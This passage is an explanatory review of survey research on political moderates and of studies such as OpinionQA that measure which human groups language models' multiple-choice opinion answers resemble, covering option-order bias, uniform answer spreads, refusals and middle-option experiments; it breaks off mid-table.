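Surveys usually identify moderates by asking people to describe themselves. In the 2020 American National Election Study, 22.9 per cent of respondents chose "moderate or middle of the road". Another 17.1 per cent said they hadn't thought much about where they stood. This second group would make up more than two-fifths of a middle category that combined the two answers.

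Political scientists have long suspected that people who call themselves moderates are a mixed group. On average they are less educated, less informed and less politically active, and some researchers conclude that they have no ideology. Others point out that many of them lean towards a party when pressed.

In *Moderates*, Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2023) tried to classify people by their answers to policy questions rather than by how they described themselves. They used American surveys from 2012 to 2018, with more than 280,000 respondents who had each answered at least 20 policy questions. They reduced every question to a more liberal and a more conservative option. Someone who gives a mix of the two might hold centrist views, combine strong liberal views with strong conservative ones, or not be paying attention. A centrist's answers should be predictable from the content of the questions.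 For example, a centrist would oppose both raising the minimum wage to $20 an hour, a conservative answer, and cutting it to $5, a liberal one.

Their statistical model has a formula for each type of respondent, giving the probability that person i picks a particular one of the two answers to question j:

- one-dimensional: Λ(βj(xi − αj))
- mixed views: λj
- inattentive: 1/2

In the formula for one-dimensional respondents, xi is the person's position on a line from liberal to conservative. αj is the point on that line at which a person is equally likely to give either answer, and βj measures how sharply the question separates people on either side of that point. The function Λ turns the result into a probability. People with mixed views have no position on the line and all share the same probability λj, which can vary by question. Inattentive people are treated as equally likely to give either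 answer.

The model then calculates how likely each formula makes a person's whole set of answers. Suppose that on each of 20 questions, people with mixed views have an 80 per cent chance of giving one particular answer. The chance of a person giving that answer all 20 times is about 1.2 per cent under this formula and about one in a million under the coin-toss formula, so the pattern is about 12,000 times as likely under the first. The model weights the results for the three formulas by the estimated size of each group and gives each person three probabilities, one for each group. For 74 per cent of respondents, one of the three was above 0.9.

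About 73 per cent of respondents fitted the one-dimensional type best. Most of the remaining 27 per cent were people with mixed views, and the rest were inattentive. The number of moderates depends on where one sets the cutoffs on that dimension. Fowler (2022), in a summary for a London School of Economics blog, describes most of the one-dimensional group as moderate. When the paper compares answers on particular policies, it divides this group into thirds and treats the middle third, about 24 per cent of all respondents, as the centrists.

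Fowler and colleagues checked the model's sorting in several ways. A smaller survey from 2010 asked separately about abolishing the minimum wage and raising it to $15. People the model placed near the centre of the line were the most likely to oppose both. Those it classed as inattentive were about equally likely to give any of the four combinations of answers, including support for both changes, but there were only ten of them. On questions the model had not used, centrists were much less likely than liberals or conservatives to take positions few other people held.

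### Strong views that average out to the middle

David Broockman, a political scientist at Berkeley, had earlier argued that many apparent moderates are not moderate. A voter who wants much higher taxes on the rich and a complete ban on abortion gives one very liberal answer and one very conservative answer, which average out to the middle. Broockman and Lauderdale (2025) argue in a critique, also titled *Moderates*, that the method of Fowler and colleagues does not solve this problem.

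Broockman and Lauderdale object to the formula for mixed views. It gives everyone of this type the same set of answer probabilities, so it can describe only one combination of views. It could describe libertarians, who are conservative on the economy and liberal on social questions. People with the reverse combination would then fit it badly, and the model would often place them near the centre of the liberal-conservative line, the closest remaining fit. In geometric terms, they argue, one-dimensional respondents can be anywhere on a line, while people with mixed views must all be close to a single point, and more people will be near a line than near a point whatever they believe.

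Broockman and Lauderdale tested the model on simulated respondents whose real views they knew. A third of these respondents held views on 15 subjects, with their view on one subject unrelated to their views on the others. The model still classed about three-quarters of this group as one-dimensional. It also labelled about twice as many of them moderate as in the other two-thirds, although every third had the same share of moderate views on individual subjects.

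The simulation casts more doubt on the 73 per cent figure than on the existence of real centrists. It shows that the method can produce a large one-dimensional group where none exists, but not how often this happens with real voters. The minimum-wage check gives some support to Fowler and colleagues, though someone who opposes both abolishing the minimum wage and raising it to $15 could want almost anything in between.

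Questions that offer people a moderate policy give more direct evidence. In work Broockman published in 2016, only 18 per cent of voters supported a policy more moderate than both parties' policies on the typical issue. Voters who mixed liberal and conservative views were no more likely to support such a policy than consistent liberals or conservatives. This suggests that a good part of the apparent middle consists of people with strong views that don't match either party's. A firm estimate of its size would require offering several policies on each issue and asking the same people again later to distinguish settled opinions from passing ones, as Broockman and Lauderdale recommend.

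### What "closest to moderates" could mean

Who counts as a moderate affects whether a hedging chatbot resembles the group. Suppose a chatbot always picks 3 on questions with five options. It has an alignment score of 1 with a centrist who does the same, and also with someone who picks 3 to avoid admitting that they have no opinion. It scores only 0.50 with a voter who answers 1 on income and 5 on abortion, the same as it would with a polarised group. Any of these three people might call themselves a moderate.

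If most moderates were of Broockman's kind, a chatbot that stuck to the middle would not match them especially well. When it does match them, the likely reason is that many people in the group also choose the middle, and the score does not distinguish the centrists among them from those with no opinion. On little-known subjects such as the European Commission, the British evidence suggests that most people who choose the middle have no opinion. On familiar subjects such as abortion, more of them are probably centrists, so a match would be somewhat better evidence of a shared position.

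The centrists in the study by Fowler and colleagues also showed their moderation without using a midpoint. Each question offered only two sides, and the centrists picked one every time, rejecting proposals that went too far in either direction. A chatbot that instead says each proposal has advantages and disadvantages is hedging where a centrist would answer.

Researchers could also leave out people's middle answers that mean "don't know" before they look for the human group closest to the model. Those who reuse an existing survey can do this only if the interviewers asked people why they chose the middle answer.

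## OpinionQA, 2023: why early models came out closest to moderates

In the OpinionQA study, several early language models gave answers closer to those of moderates than to those of liberals or conservatives. The models are long out of date, but later audits still use the study's questions and scoring. Other researchers have since rerun the test and proposed a simpler explanation, that the models' answers barely depended on the questions.

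Santurkar and colleagues took their 1,498 questions from Pew surveys carried out between 2017 and 2021. They compared the answers of 60 US groups with those of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Four were base models, trained only to continue text from the internet: OpenAI's ada and davinci, and AI21's j1-grande and j1-jumbo. The companies had tuned the other five to follow instructions or to give answers that people prefer. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 was the most advanced of the five.

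### How the study scores evasive answers

Santurkar and colleagues left "Refused" out of the score. If the last of the remaining options was a hedge, such as "Neither" or "About the same", they gave it the mean of the other options' values.

This rule treats quite different answers the same way. One Pew question asks whether men or women in top business positions are better at working out compromises. Its last option is "no difference", which many people would consider a firm opinion about the sexes. Another question asks whether convicted criminals serve too much or too little time in prison, and someone who answers "about the right amount" supports current sentencing. A third asks about white people darkening their skin for a Halloween costume, and its last option is "not sure". Under the rule, this answer counts as 2.5, halfway between "sometimes acceptable" and "rarely acceptable", so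 a person with no view is treated as having an intermediate one.

Only the option letters counted towards the score. On average, they received at least 30 per cent of each model's probability, and notably more in the tuned models. In some base models, more than half of the probability may have gone to replies that did not count.

### A small lead for moderates

The table gives each model's alignment score with Americans grouped by how they describe their own politics.

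| Model | Very conservative | Conservative | Moderate | Liberal | Very liberal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada (base) | 0.811 | 0.810 | 0.822 | 0.798 | 0.791 |
| davinci (base) | 0.772 | 0.773 | 0.792 | 0.774 | 0.768 |
| j1-grande (base) | 0.805 | 0.800 | 0.810 | 0.786 | 0.780 |
| j1-jumbo (base) | 0.797 | 0.796 | 0.814 | 0.792 | 0.785 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta | 0.778 | 0.780 | 0.804 | 0.788 | 0.782 |
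| text-ada-001 | 0.702 | 0.707 | 0.706 | 0.696 | 0.688 |
| text-davinci-001 | 0.697 | 0.707 | 0.716 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.734 | 0.748 | 0.763 | 0.767 | 0.761 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.661 | 0.683 | 0.705 | 0.721 | 0.711 |

Moderates were the closest group for all four base models. Ada, for example, scored 0.822 with moderates and 0.798 with liberals. The most advanced model, text-davinci-003, was closest to liberals, scoring 0.721 with them and 0.705 with moderates.

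These gaps are small, since a difference of 0.024 on a question with five options is about a tenth of a step along the scale. The gap between moderates and the second-closest group was often even smaller. j1-grande scored 0.810 with moderates and 0.805 with people who call themselves very conservative, and text-davinci-001 scored 0.001 higher with moderates than with liberals.

The differences between models are much larger. Of the nine models, ada had the highest score with every group in the table, including liberals. Its closest group was moderates, yet it was still closer to liberals than text-davinci-003 was, whose closest group was liberals. Ada was by far the smallest of the four base models, with 350 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) against 175 billion for davinci. A model that small is unlikely to have learned the most about American opinion, so its high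 scores probably have another cause.

The patterns were similar when people were grouped by education or party. Ada was closest to people who had not finished high school, with a score of 0.835 against 0.800 for people with postgraduate education. Among party groups, it was closest to people who called themselves "something else" rather than Republican, Democrat or independent. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the base models resemble one another because they learned from similar groups of internet writers. That could be part of the reason, but it isn't obvious why internet text should best reflect people who did not finish high school.

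"Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?" notes that the groups whose opinions are closest to those of OpenAI's tuned models resemble the workers OpenAI reported hiring to rate and write answers, many of whom were young and had a college degree. The paper describes this only as a resemblance, because OpenAI has not disclosed the data and workers behind its commercial models.

### One answer where people give several

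text-davinci-003 scored low partly because it typically put more than 0.99 of its probability on one option, whereas people in any large group disagree with one another. Santurkar and colleagues therefore asked whether the model was unlike every group or was always giving some group's most common answer.

The OpinionQA study compared the models with liberals, moderates and conservatives on contentious subjects, using both each group's actual answers and a "modal" version in which nearly everyone gives the group's most common answer. It created the modal version with temperature scaling, which raises each option's share to the power of 1/T and then rescales the results to sum to one. With T set at 0.001, the power is 1,000, so even a split of 50.1 to 49.9 per cent becomes about 98 to 2.

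On these subjects, text-davinci-003's answers were close to the modal views of liberals and moderates. For instance, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 per cent, which Santurkar and colleagues describe as almost a caricature of the groups it resembles. On religion, however, its answers were closest to those of conservatives.

The modal analysis also shows a weakness in the alignment score. As in the income example, a model can score better with moderates by picking every option equally often than by always giving their most common answer.

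Text-davinci-003 and the base models resembled moderates in different ways. The tuned model consistently chose one option, and on contentious subjects this was often the option moderates chose most. That is better evidence of a shared position than the base models' resemblance, which was a match between two spread-out distributions. But the tuned model also matched liberals' most common answers, so this evidence doesn't establish that it was a moderate. Where the most common answer was a hedge, the match could also come from a general tendency to hedge.

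### Refusals by models that may not have been reluctant

The study compared refusals separately. Among people, 1.5 per cent of answers were "Refused". The base models put between 13 and 21 per cent of their probability on that option, j1-grande the most. The later OpenAI models were much closer to people, at 1.8 per cent for text-davinci-001, 3.8 for text-davinci-002 and 2.0 for text-davinci-003.

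The four base models' "Refused" rates averaged 16 per cent, which is about what chance would produce, so they need not show reluctance. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025), which reuses the dataset, reports between 2 and 19 options per question, most commonly 5. A model that answers at random would pick "Refused" 20 per cent of the time if it is one of five options, and about 17 per cent if it is added to those five. Reluctance would also be a strange explanation, because it would mean that the untuned models were the most cautious about giving opinions, even though the encouragement to stay out of contentious issues comes from developers, not internet text.

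Leaving out "Refused" is also unlikely to have produced the moderate result. If a model spreads its probability evenly over six options, removing one and rescaling leaves an even spread over the other five. Leaving it out would matter more for a model that refuses most of the time and otherwise leans left.

The tuned models' low refusal rates are weak evidence of how they would have behaved in conversation. Santurkar and colleagues observe that models tuned on human feedback rarely declined to answer in the multiple-choice format, even though their developers encourage them not to take sides. A prompt that lists lettered options and ends with "Answer:" leaves a model little room to explain a refusal.

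Even when models can write freely, a reply counted as a refusal may be a failure to follow the format. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* asked three small models open-ended OpinionQA questions and counted unusable replies as "Refused" along with explicit refusals. When the models reasoned before answering, Mistral7B's count fell from 116 to 44 out of 3,160 replies, and the other two models' counts also fell. The paper attributes this to fewer off-target replies. If that is right, many of the original "refusals" were not cases of avoiding the subject.

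### What happens when the options change places

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues questioned whether the models were responding to the content of survey questions at all. Their main test used 25 questions from the American Community Survey, an annual US Census Bureau survey covering facts such as sex, health insurance and employment. About 3.2 million people had answered. They split almost evenly on some questions, such as sex, while on others most gave the same answer, such as not having given birth in the past year.

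The researchers measured how evenly answers are spread with normalised entropy:

entropy = −(the sum, over all options, of share × log share) / log(number of options)

An entropy of 1 means that all options are equally common, and 0 means that everyone picks the same one. On a yes/no question, a split of 95 to 5 per cent gives about 0.29. Each base model had much the same entropy on every question, whereas a model whose answers resembled the population's would have high entropy on the question about sex and low entropy on the one about giving birth. Entropy varied far more between models, and rose with model size.

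Much of this came from a tendency to pick certain letters. To measure it, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues asked each question with the options in different orders and recorded how often the model picked "A", whichever answer it stood for. They call the difference between this rate and an equal share "A-bias". All the models, including the tuned ones, had a substantial A-bias, and it was strongest in those with a few billion parameters or fewer.

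The researchers suspected that models tended to choose "A" because it often begins English sentences. They replaced the label "B" with "I", which begins sentences even more often, and small models then tended to choose "I". Next they tried letters about equally frequent in English, such as R, S and N. The preference for particular letters weakened somewhat, but the models became more sensitive to an option's position in the list.

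This kind of preference can create the appearance of an opinion or an identity. GPT-2 could seem to represent a population with far too many men when the options were in their usual order, and one with far too many women when the order was reversed. An auditor who used only one order would report that skew as a finding about the model.

To cancel the preference, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all possible orders of the choices, or a large sample of them when there were too many. In their example, the question about giving birth, the model puts a probability of about 0.8 on "A" whether "A" means yes or no. The average is close to an even split, although nearly everyone in the census data answers no.

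After this adjustment, the base models' entropy was close to 1 on every question, whatever their size. The tuned models' answers varied more with the question but were generally still more evenly spread than people's. All the models were closer to the uniform baseline than to the US population or any of the 50 states. Even GPT-4, the model most similar to people, was closer to the census than to the uniform baseline on only 6 of the 25 questions.

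A model that reflected the population would say that "this person" had probably not given birth in the past year, even if it had been told nothing about them. An even split is a sensible answer to the question about the person's sex, since the model has no way to know it. This lack of information is less of a problem for opinion questions, and the researchers repeated the test on those too.

### Groups that are close to uniform

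A model whose answers are evenly spread will be closest to the group whose answers are most evenly spread. On the census questions, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that every model appeared closest to the states whose answers had the highest entropy, and that differences between the models largely disappeared after the adjustment.

They then reran the OpinionQA test with the same Pew questions, 60 groups and alignment score. Every model they tested aligned more closely with the uniform baseline than with any human group, and alignment with a group rose with the entropy of its answers. Moderates had the answers closest to uniform among the ideological groups, as did people on low incomes among the income groups, and Protestants and Catholics among the religious ones. Santurkar and colleagues had found the base models closest to these same groups. The two groups they had singled out as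 poorly represented, widowed people and those aged 65 or over, had the answers furthest from uniform in their categories.

A group's answers can be spread almost evenly across the options even if its members aren't moderates, since opposing views and guesses also produce that spread. This could be why ada was closest to people who chose "something else" as their party.

The correlation alone would not be conclusive, because a model that had absorbed the opinions of low-income moderates would also score highest with groups whose answers are evenly spread. Two results count against this explanation. The base models' answers stayed close to uniform on questions where people overwhelmingly agree, and the uniform baseline matched the models better than any group did.

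### How much of the moderate result this explains

Santurkar and colleagues had already repeated their own analysis with shuffled options and concluded that the main trends held up. They gave all the models the same random order for each question, whereas Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over many orders. The table shows the moderates' lead over liberals, calculated from the scores in the original and shuffled versions. A negative number means that liberals were closer.

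| Model | Lead in the survey's order | Lead in the shuffled order |
|---|---|---|
| ada (base) | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| davinci (base) | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| j1-grande (base) | 0.024 | 0.022 |
| j1-jumbo (base) | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta | 0.016 | 0.020 |
| text-ada-001 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| text-davinci-001 | 0.001 | −0.008 |
| text-davinci-002 | −0.004 | −0.014 |
| text-davinci-003 | −0.016 | −0.021 |

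After shuffling, the base models were still closest to moderates, whose lead over liberals hardly changed. This does little to support the original finding, because a model that ignored the questions would produce the same result. If a model always picked "A", shuffling would make it choose an arbitrary answer to each question, and arbitrary answers are on average closest to groups that avoid the ends of the scale. The base models' scores with moderates also became more alike, ranging from 0.792 to 0.822 in the survey's order and from 0.800 to 0.811 after shuffling, as one would expect if many of the differences between the models came from preferences for particular letters.

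The same explanation doesn't fit text-davinci-003 well. A model that ignored the questions should be closest to moderates, but this one was closest to liberals, and shuffling the options slightly increased its lean towards them. Shuffling also moved the two earlier davinci models towards liberals. Preferences for certain answer letters could have hidden part of a liberal lean in these models, but are unlikely to have created it.

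Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the shift towards liberals after tuning could be an artefact. Their evidence comes from three tuned Meta models, Llama 2 70B Chat and two versions of Llama 3 Instruct. With the answer choices in the survey's order, these models' scores did not follow the groups' entropy. When the results were averaged over different orders, the models behaved much like their base versions. This shows that an apparent preference for a group can vanish in some tuned models, but the researchers left OpenAI's models out of the Pew test because of the cost, so they did not check text-davinci-003 on the questions where it had looked liberal.

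Two versions of their paper differ on this point. One says that the entropy of the groups "partially explains" the earlier findings, while the version in the NeurIPS proceedings says that it "explains" them. The more cautious wording fits the evidence better, because the uniform explanation accounts well for the base models' closeness to moderates but not for the liberal lean of text-davinci-003.

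A drift towards uniform answers is also different from hedging. The base models matched moderates by giving every option some probability, including the most extreme ones, rather than by choosing "neither" or declining to answer. The average happened to resemble a group whose members disagree. A chatbot that avoids taking sides would concentrate its answers on the middle options, so their entropy would be low.

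### Option order and uniform answers in newer models

Later studies repeat parts of this check, and option order still matters a great deal in small models. Williams and colleagues reversed the answer scale for half of their samples from a model with about 3.5 billion parameters. The average answer shifted by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than eight times the gap between moderates and liberals for ada. The researchers note that order effects in human surveys are usually modest.

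Reversing a scale disrupts it less than shuffling does, because the options stay in a logical order. But the midpoint of a five-point scale is third in both versions, so reversal can't distinguish a model that tends to pick the third option from one that tends to pick the midpoint. An auditor has to move the midpoint to a different position to tell them apart.

*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* likewise found systematic order effects in every model it tested on OpinionQA questions with four options. With some orderings of three options, two of the models gave answers that seemed largely independent of the question.

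Larger models are less likely to give evenly spread answers. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), GPT-6-sol simulated survey respondents ranking policy options. The average gap between its answers and the population's was 31 percentage points with the options in their original order and 33 with the order randomised, so option order was not the main source of error. The simulated answers also varied much less than real ones. On a question about housing, 98.8 per cent of simulated respondents put the same policy among their top two choices, compared with 33.7 per cent of real respondents.

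*Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) found an earlier sign of this when it asked GPT-3.5-Turbo to answer as members of various groups. The model failed to match human answers for more groups on the questions where people's answers were most evenly spread. A model whose answers drifted towards a uniform distribution should have done best on those questions. However, both studies assigned the models personas, and the models' answers without personas may be different.

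*SimBench* (2025) also used a uniform baseline, to score how well 45 models predict people's answers. A score of 0 means a model did no better than assuming every answer is equally popular, and 100 means a perfect match. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.80, while most models scored below 20 and ten scored below zero. These scores do not show whose views the models' default answers resemble, because predicting a population's answers is a different task from giving one's own.

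The liberal lean also appears in newer models. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 on the OpinionQA questions and found scores of 0.717 with liberals and 0.660 with conservatives, a wider gap than for text-davinci-003. It did not report a score for moderates, so the model could still have been closest to them. A further-trained version labelled "Econ-Left" leaned more towards Democrats over Republicans, but its score with liberals fell slightly, to 0.711. As with text-davinci-003, a model can lean further towards one side while matching that side's spread of opinion less well.

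*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) found a similar result without using answer options. People rated models' written replies on political issues, and liberals approved of the default replies of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama more than conservatives did. The difference was largest for GPT, whose average approval was 0.72 among liberals and 0.60 among conservatives. A model's preference for certain answer letters cannot have affected these ratings, but people may approve of a reply for its tone or reasoning as well as for the side it takes.

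A full repeat of the 2023 test would ask current chat models the Pew questions without assigning a persona, average the results over many orderings of the options, and report the scores for moderates alongside those for a hypothetical respondent who picks every option equally often. If the models still came closest to moderates, the spread of their answers would show whether they were unrelated to the questions or concentrated on the middle options.

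## Experiments that add or remove a middle or opt-out answer

One way to tell a moderate position from a habit of choosing the middle is to change the answer options and ask again. A model with a settled position on income differences should take the same side whether or not the survey offers "neither agree nor disagree". If the model is choosing the middle out of habit, its answers should change when the options do.

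Removing the middle option does not by itself distinguish hedging from centrism, since a real centrist would also have to pick another answer. But a centrist should move only to the mildest answer on either side, and should still take clear sides on other subjects.

Removing the middle option can also change which group a model matches most closely. In the invented income survey, the model that always picks 3 is closest to the moderates. Suppose the researcher deletes option 3, the model picks "agree" instead, and the people who had chosen 3 split among the other options in the same proportions as the rest of their group. On the four remaining options, the model scores 0.753 with progressives and 0.722 with moderates, so it is now closest to the progressives.

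### Pressing a model for an answer

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues asked whether language models' answers mean much when a prompt pressures them to choose. They studied the Political Compass, an online questionnaire that researchers had often used to measure models' political leanings. Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) report in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* that, in the earlier study, prompts that insisted on a choice produced the most usable answers, but models often contradicted those answers when they could reply to an equivalent question in their own words.

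Researchers who press a model to answer may produce an opinion it would not otherwise have expressed, but those who don't may have little to analyse. Rupprecht and colleagues report that, without such pressure, models returned a valid option label too rarely for statistical analysis to be feasible.

Newer work still finds large differences between formats. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), a test of political stances based on politicians' social media posts, put each multiple-choice question in five wordings. In 1,460 of 2,000 cases, a model gave the same stance at least four times out of five. Three different methods of asking all produced the same stance in only 714 of those 1,460 cases (48.9 per cent), or 36 per cent of the original 2,000.

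Some of the conflicts between the methods came from replies that leaned only weakly to one side. Among the conflicting cases they examined, the researchers found 22 replies that agreed or disagreed only indirectly, cautiously or with qualifications, and three labels that the judge (a model that classified the replies) got wrong. A classifier that has to choose a side would record a stance for a weakly leaning reply, even though a person might call it a hedge.

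### Removing "don't know" and changing the middle

Rupprecht and colleagues systematically changed the answer options for 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. They tested nine models, from the very small Llama 3.2 1B to Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They asked each version of each question 25 times, for a total of 167,400 simulated interviews.

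One version left out "don't know". Another added or removed a middle option such as "neutral", which switched the scale between an odd and an even number of options. The prompt told the model that it must pick one of the options. The researchers call this a forced-choice prompt, but most versions included "don't know", so it was less strict than a format with no middle option and no way to decline.

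The experiment tested for two habits known from human surveys. In opinion floating, respondents who would have said "don't know" move towards the middle of the scale when the survey doesn't offer that answer. Central tendency bias is a habit of choosing the middle option when there is one. Tjuatja and colleagues had already tested language models in 2024 for opinion floating, habitual agreement, and the effects of option order and scale structure. Rupprecht and colleagues extended that work to a different survey and more models.

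The table gives the share of questions on which selected models produced exactly the same distribution of answers after each change.

| Model | "Don't know" removed | Scale switched between odd and even |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 81% | 53% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 27% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11% | 3% |

An exact match over 25 attempts is a strict standard. The second column should also be lower even if a model's opinions are stable, because a model that chose the middle option has to change its answer when that option is removed. The direction of the changes is therefore more informative than their number.

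No model showed opinion floating consistently. Answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B tended weakly to shift towards the centre when the "don't know" option was removed, while those from the larger models barely changed. Qwen and Llama 3.1 8B also had high non-response rates, often above 30 per cent, counting both "don't know" and unusable replies. Llama 3.3 70B's rate was typically below 10 per cent. A model that rarely gives "don't know" answers has few that could shift, so its stability is only weak evidence against opinion floating.

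The position of "don't know" complicates the test further. It came last in the original list, and all nine models tended to favour the last option. Llama 3.1 8B chose the same answer more than 20 times as often when it came last as when it came first. Removing "don't know" therefore also moved a different answer into last place, usually one at the end of the scale, such as "not important at all". A model that had picked "don't know" because it came last might then switch to that extreme answer, offsetting a shift towards the centre in its other answers.

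The evidence for central tendency was stronger. All nine models moved towards the centre when a scale had five options instead of four. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini and Mistral did so on scales of every length, while the smaller models' results were mixed. On scales with 11 options, every model except Llama 3.2 1B chose the middle significantly more often than any other answer. The questions came from ten subject areas, including trust, institutions and moral judgements, so a general habit explains this better than a moderate view on every subject. But the study compared the models with a uniform spread of answers, so it doesn't show whether they favoured the middle more than people would on the same altered scales.

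Non-response depended more on the subject. On questions about elections, Qwen 2.5 7B failed to give a valid answer on the scale 91.3 per cent of the time, even with the original wording. The researchers suspect that restrictions on sensitive topics are the cause. They also added a sentence telling the model that it had "better" not refuse, which had little effect on the larger models but increased refusals by Qwen and Yi 1.5 6B on most topics.

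Models do not choose an opt-out merely because it is on the list. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) added "none of the above" to selection problems with a right answer. None of the four models ever chose it when another option was correct. When it was the correct answer, GPT-5.2 chose it 61 per cent of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 59 per cent, OSS-120B 56 per cent and Claude 4.5 Sonnet only 3 per cent. Opinion questions are different because they have no correct answer that would make an opt-out a mistake, and two studies from 2026 report very different opt-out rates on them.

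### Neutral answers common in one study and rare in another

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared 24 models' stated preferences between values with the preferences shown in their choices of action. To measure stated preferences, they asked each model to choose between two of 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, without describing a situation. In one version the model had to name one of the two, and in the other it could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". When these additional answers were available, the models used them between 48.2 and 100 per cent of the time.

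*Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?* (Nikolaev, 2026) tested models on policy disputes that divide people within the same political camp. Examples include nuclear power, which France uses and Germany has abandoned, and sex work, which is legal and regulated in New Zealand, while Sweden criminalises buying it. The models answered on a five-point scale running from support for one policy to support for the other, with indifference in the middle. They rarely declared themselves neutral. Where they took a side, different models agreed to a remarkable degree, but their answers were often incoherent, so the lack of neutrality is not good evidence of settled opinions.

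The answer options could explain much of the difference. On Nikolaev's scale, a model that leans slightly towards nuclear power can choose the option next to the middle, which counts as taking a side. In the task by Mahajan and colleagues, a model with an equally slight preference between truthfulness and privacy must either name a winner outright or give a neutral answer.

The proportion of neutral options also affects how often a model would choose one by chance. Two of the four options are neutral in one study and one of five in the other, so a model answering at random would be neutral 50 per cent of the time in the first and 20 per cent in the second. The lowest rate that Mahajan and colleagues found is about what chance would produce, but rates close to 100 per cent are far above it and need another explanation.

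The labels also differ. "Depends" means that circumstances matter, whereas the middle of Nikolaev's scale means indifference. In the German experiment on human respondents, many more people chose the middle when it was labelled "it depends". A model could reasonably answer that its view of nuclear power depends on the alternatives without claiming to be indifferent.

The questions themselves may matter even more. Whether truthfulness should come before privacy depends on the situation, which the task leaves out, whereas a policy question supplies at least some of it. The other half of the study by Mahajan and colleagues provides a partial check. They gave the same models dilemmas with a described situation and two possible actions, again allowing "Equal Preference" and "Depends". Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 mostly chose an action. On the abstract pairs, every model had been neutral at least 48.2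 per cent of the time, so the added detail seems to have made these two considerably more decisive. Variants of Mistral 3 8B remained neutral in nearly all the dilemmas, which looks more like a response style.

The way the researchers collected answers may have contributed too. Mahajan and colleagues used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to sort the replies into categories, so their rates depend partly on how it classified ambiguous replies. Nikolaev had models rate their degree of support on a scale. If those models tended to choose the last option, as Rupprecht and colleagues found in their study, this would have moved answers from the middle towards one end of the scale. A direct test would give the same models Nikolaev's policy questions with "Depends" as an option, and the questions about abstract values on a five-point scale.

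Mahajan and colleagues also provide some evidence on whether neutral answers are informative. They ranked each model's values once from its stated preferences and once from its choices in the dilemmas, excluding neutral answers from the rankings. They then compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when the rankings have the same order, about 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

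When Llama 3.1 405B had to choose both between abstract values and in dilemmas, the correlation between its ranking of the values and its choices in the dilemmas was about 0.2. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could be neutral about the values but still had to choose in the dilemmas. If its neutral answers had been a habit unrelated to the values, dropping them would have removed comparisons more or less at random, which should not make the ranking better at predicting its choices. The increase suggests that the model tended to be neutral where its preference was weak. This is a reason to treat some neutral answers as informative, even though they don't amount to a moderate opinion.

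When models could be neutral in both tasks, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because too few decisive answers were left. The 16 abstract values, for example, form 120 pairs, and ranking them all in a single order takes at least 15 decisive comparisons. A model that is neutral on about 90 per cent of the pairs gives only about 12 decisive answers. A researcher could drop the neutral answers and still calculate some kind of ranking, but it would be weak evidence of how the model usually responds.

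### Answers after reasoning

In *Think Again!*, Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025) tested whether ten models would take sides more often after reasoning, as they should if they were neutral only because they had not considered the question. The 20 topics included surrogacy, immigration and the regulation of AI. The options ranged from one side to the other, with "neutral" in the middle and "refused" as a separate choice. Each model answered directly, then after writing out its reasoning, and finally after reviewing that reasoning.

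The study scores strong answers as 1 or −1, mild ones as 0.5 or −0.5, and neutral ones as 0. Its non-neutrality index averages the absolute values of these scores, counting refusals as 0. A model that always answers "agree" scores 0.5, and so does one that strongly agrees half the time and refuses the other half. The index therefore does not distinguish mild opinions from strong opinions mixed with refusals.

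Reasoning made six models less neutral (higher scores) and four more neutral. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.45 to 0.64, and Qwen 2.5 72B's rose from 0.36 to 0.54. Llama 3.3 70B, the least neutral model when it answered directly, fell from 0.79 to 0.69. The gap between the highest and lowest scores shrank from 0.43 to 0.25. Some of the differences between models in a survey audit may therefore come from how they answer without reasoning first, and an audit that lets them reason could rank them differently.

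The same study treats refusals differently when it measures whether a model repeats its answers. It places a refusal half a unit from "neutral", off the line between agreement and disagreement. A model that alternates between "neutral" and "refused" therefore counts as somewhat unreliable, although the non-neutrality index treats the two answers as identical.

Kour and colleagues want models to be neutral on controversial topics and consistent within each topic. They measure consistency as 1 minus the standard deviation of a model's average answers to the questions on a topic. A model that always picks "neutral" therefore gets a perfect score on both measures, even if it ignores the content of the questions. They also report a correlation of about −0.9 between expressing strong views and being consistent. Part of this follows from the definitions, since answers that are all close to neutral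 cannot be far apart.

### Compromises that models choose for their content

A middle option can also be a proposal that a respondent prefers to either side. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, added two choices to 307 moral dilemmas that had offered only two. One was a compromise, which had to keep an important aim from each side and give a concrete rule for the trade-off. The other reframed the dilemma, for example by bringing in someone whose interests the original options had ignored. Five people and 15 models judged each dilemma.

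People wrote the new options for 164 of the dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143. The table shows how often each group of respondents chose the compromise.

| Respondents | Compromise written by people | Compromise written by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
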